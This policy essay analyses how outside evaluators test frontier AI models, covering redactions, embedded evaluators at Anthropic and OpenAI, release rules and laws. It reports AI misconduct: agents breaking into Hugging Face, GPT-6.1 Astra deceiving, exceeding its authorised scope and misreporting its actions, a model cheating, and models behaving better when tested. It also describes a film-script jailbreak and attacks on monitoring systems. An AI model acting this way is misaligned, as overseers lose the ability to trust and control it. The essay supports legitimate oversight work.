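Dangerous biological information is the clearest case for withholding details. If a tester gets a model to explain how to make a virus spread more easily, publishing the method and the model's answer could help an attacker. But the tester could still report that the safeguard failed, how long it took to defeat and whether the developer has fixed it. SecureBio does roughly this. It decides what is too hazardous to publish by using a set of requests that models should refuse, by consulting academics,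 civil society and governments, or both. Government testers also withhold details about biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and about jailbreaks, a practice that AISI calls selective disclosure. Even a general announcement could attract attackers while the safeguard is still broken, which is a good reason to delay the announcement but not to withhold it permanently.

Trade secrets are hard to separate from findings, because almost any result from an unreleased model could interest a competitor. For instance, a test that shows a large improvement in a model's hacking ability reveals how far the developer has progressed. Much of that information loses its value at launch, when competitors can test the model themselves. Details of the training method stay valuable for longer, but a tester can usually describe a harm without them.

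Sometimes the explanation for a harm depends on a trade secret. For example, internal records might show that part of a model's training taught it to cheat. If the developer redacts this finding from the report, readers learn that the model cheats but not why, and other developers may repeat the mistake. If the report notes that the redaction affects its conclusions, readers would at least know that the explanation is incomplete.

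Developers can also fairly object that a report of a harm in an early checkpoint could mislead people if later training removed the harm before launch. The tester could address most of this objection by identifying the version, waiting until launch and repeating the test on the released model. The objection is much weaker when a developer uses a model inside the company for months without releasing it. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment. Under the supplier agreement, however, a model used only internally would remain "non-public" no matter how many of OpenAI's staff used it.

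The need for factual accuracy justifies showing the developer a report early better than it justifies giving the developer a veto. Developers know things that testers do not, such as the possible bug in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max checkpoint that METR tested. A developer that receives a draft can point out problems like this, and if the tester disagrees, the developer can publish a reply.

Evaluators need some secrecy too. SecureBio keeps part of its test material private and reports only overall scores, so that developers cannot train their models to pass particular tasks. For the same reason, a tester may not want the developer to keep a record of its questions. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it can avoid retaining this data on request, but not for every new model. However, other researchers cannot fully repeat a test that they cannot see. *What information should AI evaluators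 share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends maximum transparency by default, with enough detail for others to replicate the evaluation or its methods where feasible.

Narrow, openly declared redactions and a short period for repairs would therefore meet most of the developers' concerns. Readers would still depend on whoever decides what counts as narrow. A developer could label an embarrassing result a trade secret, and readers would see only that something was missing. An independent person with access to the full report could check such claims, much as the adjudicators that Cattell and colleagues propose would settle disputes about flaws.

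Even with better publication terms, the developer would still decide whether to invite a tester back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot stop developers from using future access to influence current evaluations. Adan and colleagues similarly argue that researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure may avoid findings that could lose them access. Neither work measures how often testers soften their conclusions for this reason, and METR's report on Sol shows that some do not. But a developer seldom has to explain why it stopped inviting a tester, so testers could feel this pressure even under a contract that guaranteed the right to publish.

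## Evaluators working inside the company

Even a tester who is free to publish may start too late to make much difference, because most outside tests begin when a model is nearly finished. By then, the developer's staff may have been using it for months. Partly for this reason, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing outside evaluators into their offices in the second half of 2026. These evaluators see far more than most earlier testers, but each company still controls their access and can remove confidential information from their reports.

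### Why testing a finished model comes too late

A developer's staff use a new model well before its release, for example to write code or run experiments for the next model. Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control of an AI system arise during this internal use. A model with unintended aims might start running where the company could not see it, or sabotage the training of its successor. Testing in the last weeks before release would be too late to prevent this harm.

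Apollo's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development, so no test of the final checkpoint could have caught it.

The danger also depends on how the company runs its models. An outsider who has only the model cannot find out whether the company monitors all its agents, or what staff do when an alarm goes off. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises that tested internal monitoring. In one, published in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported several new vulnerabilities from a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which its employee carried out with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Testing a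 finished model would not have exposed these weaknesses, because they were in the systems around it.

A model may behave better when it detects a test than during ordinary work, which limited what Apollo could conclude about GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator inside the company can also search records of the model's ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test.

Apollo was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this argument in September 2026, so it had something to gain. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, makes a similar case and adds that embedding can give evaluators deeper access under stronger security controls.

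### The programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal and criticizes it.

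Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish all the information behind them, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. METR would therefore see the information and publish its own conclusions about the risks.

Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). It cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic, with less access and more limited rights to publish.

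OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

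The main difference from Anthropic's arrangement with METR is that each evaluator at OpenAI has an agreed scope:

| Evaluator | Team and time | What it assesses | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with ongoing access | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it uses them | Reports that Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports |
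| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, the second agreed only in preliminary form | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; the quality of its monitoring | Its own findings |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Whether OpenAI's tests pick up deception, manipulation and cheating | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings as the work progresses |

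The evaluators at OpenAI publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's first assessment covers a single run of reinforcement learning, according to the scope quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks and can also teach it to cheat. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and looks for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR will probably not find the most serious problem if it is in a different run.

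Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal an attempt. This work could allow OpenAI to fix problems earlier than a pre-release test would. If Apollo found a training exercise that rewarded a model for switching off a monitor, OpenAI could remove the exercise before using it again.

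Goodfire's role is the furthest from an independent audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Engineers who can fix a problem may hear about it especially quickly this way, but the public may learn less about what Goodfire found.

### Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI

Transluce has published its terms in some detail. It will examine how well OpenAI's existing tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task properly). This matters for a release decision because a reassuring result means little if the test misses the behaviour.

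For six weeks from early December 2026, Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI with access to:

- a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses
- the models' raw chains of thought
- some of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training
- a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs
- documents from OpenAI's safety cases

Transluce can also use some of its own tools and tests. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected the conclusions. By contrast, OpenAI's 2025 supplier agreement required a tester to keep the terms of its work confidential.

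OpenAI has to approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI pays for computing and provides the devices, infrastructure and workspace.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access, redactions or other conditions, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If those steps fail, it can also take concerns directly to the committee. Nathan Labenz had no formal route like this when he took his worries about GPT-4 to a board member in 2022.

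Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the text in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

A separate restriction prevents Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. If it found that one of OpenAI's tests misses half the cases in which such a model deceives its user, it could report this to OpenAI and the committee but could not publish it. If the same test also failed on a released model, Transluce could publish that result, subject to redactions.

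This restriction is hard to reconcile with the reasons for embedding evaluators. Apollo argued that some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses before release, and Transluce cannot write about those models. The committee's copy partly addresses this, since its members could act on a finding that the public never sees. But the committee belongs to the organisation being assessed, and outsiders will not know whether it acted.

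Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's and calls the pilot a first step. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

### What evaluators can repeat from employees

Apollo Research's agreement also lets it publicly explain the restrictions on its work. Apollo calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the pilot. Its reports will list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how much readers can still judge for themselves.

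The rules on conversations are stricter. Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation.

Apollo also cannot publish information from these discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. The finding could go one of three ways:

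1. Apollo finds logs that show the gap, and can publish the finding on that evidence.
2. Apollo finds no logs but OpenAI attests that the engineer is right, and Apollo can publish the finding with OpenAI's confirmation.
3. OpenAI declines to attest. Apollo cannot repeat what the engineer told it, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

The rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be mistaken and an informal remark is weak evidence for a public accusation. But it gives the company control over information that may exist only in its employees' memories. A request for attestation could also reveal who spoke to the evaluator, especially if only a few people knew.

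Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Documents written for an evaluator or a safety case may leave out doubts that engineers raised in passing.

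OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that the attestation process lets them obtain official statements about things they learned informally. It said there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Employees also need to know what they may tell an evaluator. In October 2026, TechCrunch reported on disputed dismissals at OpenAI over information allegedly shared with METR. Whatever the facts of that case, staff who fear for their jobs will probably be cautious even in conversations the company has approved.

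### METR's report on Anthropic

The first major report from these arrangements came out on 5 November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and development. Some people in the field fear that AI systems will eventually build more powerful successors with little human help, and that this could happen too quickly for anyone to manage the risks. Testing a finished model can show how well it does research tasks, but not how much it has changed the work of a whole company.

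Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a rate as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one. AP (2026) reported the main estimate the same day. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and a model can improve quickly at problems with a clear right answer without improving as quickly at work that is harder to judge.

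The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends heavily on how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other developers do.

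METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. On a simple reading of the 80% figure, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

METR had access to internal documents, so it could compare Anthropic's public account with its private one. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated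 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main assessment, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had as of 15 July were low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold. An outside tester without the private report would have had much less basis for questioning Anthropic on this point.

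### What readers can still check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

Anthropic had described its power over METR's reports as narrow. These redactions may well have a narrow reason, since they concern commercial secrets and not embarrassing results, but their effect was broad because the information that best explains why Anthropic is speeding up is also what a competitor would most like to have.

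METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Readers therefore know more about the gaps than they would if METR had left the material out without comment.

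They can still check several parts of the argument:

- They can see how the estimate changes with different methods, and judge whether METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is wide enough.
- They can compare the trend with published test scores for Anthropic's released models, though not with scores for models that remain internal.
- They can compare METR's account of the August risk report with the public version.

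Readers of the redacted report can do little to check the 80% figure, which depends on METR's judgement of how Anthropic works. They also cannot tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusions from the redacted evidence. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain. A second opinion is most useful in such cases, but the redactions prevent most people from giving one.

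Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December (White, 2026). In the letter, Anthropic accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and calls this a trade-off that it continues to assess. Anthropic also said that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. This gives the conclusions some support, because Anthropic has seen all the evidence, but it is not an independent check.

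Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but does not prevent Anthropic from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. This would resemble Transluce's arrangement to give its full findings to a board committee, except that the readers would be outside the company and could judge independently whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. The public would still not see the evidence.

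### How independent embedded evaluators can be

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges compares this unfavourably with accounting, where someone who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

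METR says it has a policy for reducing conflicts of interest and discloses any that remain in its reports. It depends on donations, not developers' fees. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, which should allow it to hire more people.

METR's criticism of Anthropic's public wording is some evidence that social ties did not silence it. Gyges wrote in September, before METR published that criticism. But one critical report cannot rule out a subtler effect, such as an evaluator giving a friend's explanation the benefit of the doubt. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in, or depend financially on, a company they assess. Friendships are harder to regulate, particularly in a small field where qualified people often know each other.

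The third objection, that the company can end the arrangement, is the hardest to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for a public authority, and the law gives them access to the bank's records. They can demand changes, and the bank cannot remove them. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and it has no legal power to stop a release or order a repair.

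One advantage METR has over bank supervisors is that it can publish its findings, while they usually keep theirs about a particular bank confidential. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, so its influence depends largely on what it can tell the public, the company's board and governments. Redactions therefore limit METR more than confidentiality limits a bank supervisor, who can act on a finding without publishing it.

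Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI chose credible evaluators and that nobody forced it to invite them, but argues that the programme does not meet Altman's September pledge. In a post on X that NPR quoted, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models that matter most for assessing important safety claims. Both can be true, because evaluators may answer a narrow question well but will have less chance of discovering a problem that nobody thought to include.

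Developers have some good reasons to limit access. An evaluator that works with several rivals, as METR does with Anthropic and OpenAI, may hold secrets that each wants kept from the other. It is also an attractive target for hackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they saw nothing sensitive. Keeping the work on the company's own premises and devices reduces this risk, but it makes evaluators depend on the company for almost everything they use.

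EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter to a good assessment as well as access. Hugging Face was in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

### Proposals for common terms

On 18 September 2026, before either company had announced its programme, AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with five minimum conditions for embedded evaluations:

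1. Evaluators should be independent, keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Their pay should never depend on their findings.
2. Companies should host several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with the company.
3. Evaluators should be able to describe their methods, access and terms, and speak promptly and freely to the company's board. Redactions should protect only critical interests, such as security and privacy, and the process should have a time limit.
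4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that would survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, with exceptions for customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

The signatories include Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and people from METR and Transluce. The OpenAI pilots meet some of these conditions, since OpenAI has invited four organisations and Apollo and Transluce can describe their restrictions. But the pilots fall well short of the fifth condition because OpenAI limits access and conversations, and the ban on publishing results about internal-only models is stricter than the third allows.

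Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter two months before Transluce announced terms that it acknowledges give less than employee-level access. Accepting those terms may still have been sensible, since Transluce would probably have seen much less otherwise. Its acceptance also shows how little bargaining power an evaluator has when the company can invite someone else.

GovAI recommends that developers start now with assessments of at least three subjects: how they monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models behind them are aligned with their developers' intentions. It also recommends that assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate urgent concerns.

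By this measure, the pilots at OpenAI are short. Transluce's staff will leave after six weeks and Apollo's after four months, so they could miss a problem that appears in the next model. METR's ongoing access at Anthropic is closer to what GovAI proposes, though METR will still have to turn that access into regular reports.

Quarterly reports would also be too slow for some findings. OpenAI can release its next model in less than three months, so if an evaluator discovered a serious flaw just after one report, the next model might be public before the following report came out. Until then, the evaluator would have to persuade someone inside the company to act, so the route to the board matters at least as much as the publication schedule.

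## How release decisions are made and where outside findings enter

An evaluator who finds a serious flaw still has to persuade whoever decides whether to release the model. At the leading developers, that person is a senior executive. Most of these developers have published a safety framework that lists the capabilities they consider dangerous and the precautions each one requires. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine developers' frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stricter precautions apply.

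### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three capabilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It is meant to address harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a tester finds that a model reinforces social biases or encourages emotional reliance, OpenAI handles the problem under other policies.

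OpenAI sets two thresholds for each capability. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice create a known biological threat, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and requires them during development if the model is Critical.

A release decision goes through these steps:

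1. Staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert red teaming or an outside evaluation.
3. For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains.
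4. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or changing the safeguards or the terms of release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the decision.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Outside evidence is advisory at OpenAI, and no outside result automatically triggers a safeguard or blocks a release. OpenAI arranges independent evaluations only if it thinks a model needs deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". The Safety Advisory Group may also ask outside experts for an opinion, which it weighs with other evidence.

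An outside result can still have a large effect if the group accepts it. Suppose an evaluator reports evidence that a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. If the group agrees that the model has High capability, OpenAI's rules require adequate safeguards before release. The framework gives the evaluator no right of appeal if the group finds the evidence unconvincing.

The group's power is also limited, because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and can make decisions without it. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. The same finding could therefore lead to a weaker response after a competitor's release.

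A finding can also arrive after the release. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it has reasonable evidence that they are not working, and a tester's report of a jailbreak would presumably qualify. The framework sets no deadline for this review.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the EU. OpenAI describes the older framework as the foundation of its approach. The new one has a lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless added safeguards reduce the risk enough, but says only that it "may" seek outside experts' views on the risk.

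### Rules that changed during 2026

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any of its models reached Critical capability. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Astra having reached that level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later the company told reporters it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release, and still cited the existing framework for both judgements.

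Under the 2025 text, OpenAI should halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI describes a narrower response to the Hugging Face break-in. It paused some training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back a large training run until 28 August, when it had put new safety and security requirements in place. A tester could not have predicted these steps from the published rules, though OpenAI may have had good reasons for treating them as sufficient. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its safety practices during training.

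It is also unclear who handles the evidence. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI says its preparations for Astra included a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", so a model that fails should not reach the company's own staff. Neither of OpenAI's published frameworks gives an external test the power to stop a model.

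### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic also leaves the final decision to its executives. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it rewrote in February 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's risk reports. The policy sometimes requires outside review of these reports. A reviewer can publicly criticise Anthropic's reasoning, as METR did in November, but cannot overrule the company.

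Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google makes a model that reaches a "critical capability level" generally available only after an internal governance body has judged the safety case adequate. Google may also bring in outside evaluators to help assess how close a model is to that level. At all three companies, an outside result can inform the decision, but someone inside the company has to accept it before it has any effect.

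### What laws and formal commitments add

A law could require a developer to let outsiders test a model, to disclose what they found, or to act on it. These duties are separate, and a developer could fulfil the first two and still release the model unchanged. The main laws and commitments compare as follows:

| Law or commitment | Duty to test | Duty to disclose | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | Available outside reports go to the EU's AI Office | Proceed only if the developer judges the risk acceptable |
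| California's SB 53 | No duty to use outsiders | Publish how far outside evaluators were involved | Follow the developer's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | No duty to use outsiders | Similar to California's; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Follow the developer's own framework |
| White House Accord | Hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 | Not covered by the deadlines | Not covered by the deadlines |

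The EU code has the strongest duty to test. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but they can do the testing themselves. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, and companies that sign it agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. The code has a 20-day benchmark for testing but no deadline for the developer to act on the result.

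Signatories may put a model on the market only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, they have to take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. The developer makes this determination, so an outside finding has legal consequences mainly if it changes the developer's assessment or persuades the AI Office to intervene.

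A late finding could also lead OpenAI to update its EU risk report. OpenAI says it will do so if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined. It also considers an update every six months, but regards one as unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. At OpenAI's recent pace of releases, that exception could apply often.

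California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they also have to summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though they could comply by reporting that they used none.

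SB 53 also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the law, so its promise not to deploy a model with unacceptable risk is potentially enforceable. The framework's statement that OpenAI "may" consult outsiders is not enforceable, because it doesn't commit the company to consulting anyone.

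The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 prohibited a developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that prohibition and brought the law close to California's.

Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December under the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could be in place a month before they have a common standard to audit against. Mowshowitz considers it plausible that OpenAI's embedded assessments fulfil its commitments under the Accord.

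### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which had come out earlier in September. It had planned to launch the new model in October. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help.

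Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it accurately reported its actions.

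The published accounts attribute these results to OpenAI's own testing and mention no outside testers. Outsiders could still have contributed. Under OpenAI's 2025 contract terms, a tester who had found the same problem would have needed permission to say so. There was also no system card, where OpenAI would normally have listed outside tests, because there was no launch.

Outsiders may have indirectly influenced the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, and UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets. In both cases a model overstepped its limits, and the same kind of behaviour later counted against GPT-6.1 Astra. But there is no public record that either finding led OpenAI to design the tests or set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

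OpenAI appears to have become stricter. In July it released Sol with a warning, although its own simulations had shown a similar problem. Two months later, this kind of result helped stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened in between, is at least as likely an explanation as any tester's report, because OpenAI said it raised its alignment thresholds in response to the break-in. Astra may also simply have misbehaved more than Sol, but OpenAI has not published the scores that would show whether it did.

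Outside academics welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but could not assess it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation, and said such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold a model that missed its safety threshold, but said the available information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

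With this decision, OpenAI gave up a planned product, which is good evidence that the company's own tests can stop a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases. This case does not show whether an outsider's result could also stop a release.

### A scale for judging the response

Developers respond to outside findings in ways that range from silence to cancelling a release. The outcome scale below sorts these responses into six steps:

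| Step | What has to be on record |
|---|---|
| No documented response | Someone has published the finding, but there is no sign of what the developer did |
| Recorded only | The developer acknowledges the finding but reports no change because of it |
| Safeguard changed | The developer changes a filter, account rule, product setting or other protection around the model |
| Model changed | The developer trains the model differently |
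| Release delayed or restricted | The model comes out later, to fewer people or with fewer features |
| Release withheld | The developer does not release that version |

If a finding leads to several responses, the case is rated at the highest step on the scale that the evidence supports. The scale measures how far the developer departed from its plans, not how well it protected people, since a good filter may prevent more harm than delaying release by a week.

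Developers change their models constantly, so a change that follows a finding may have another cause. Three questions help to separate the cases:

- Did the finding come before the change?
- Does a document link the two?
- Had the developer already found the problem itself?

Suppose a tester reports on 3 March that a chatbot will explain how to disable a building's gas alarms if the request is disguised as a film script, and the developer retrains its filter on 10 March. The retraining came after the report, but the developer might have been planning it for months. If the developer states in the system card that the tester's film-script attack prompted the change, there is much stronger evidence that the report led to the retraining.

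Now suppose the developer's records show that its own staff found the same trick on 20 February and had already begun collecting examples for the new filter. In that case, the tester confirmed a known problem. The report may still have persuaded managers to give the repair priority, but the developer would probably have fixed the filter anyway. Outsiders rarely see such records, so the third question is usually the hardest to answer. A developer that says it had already found a problem may be right, but it has an incentive to say so.

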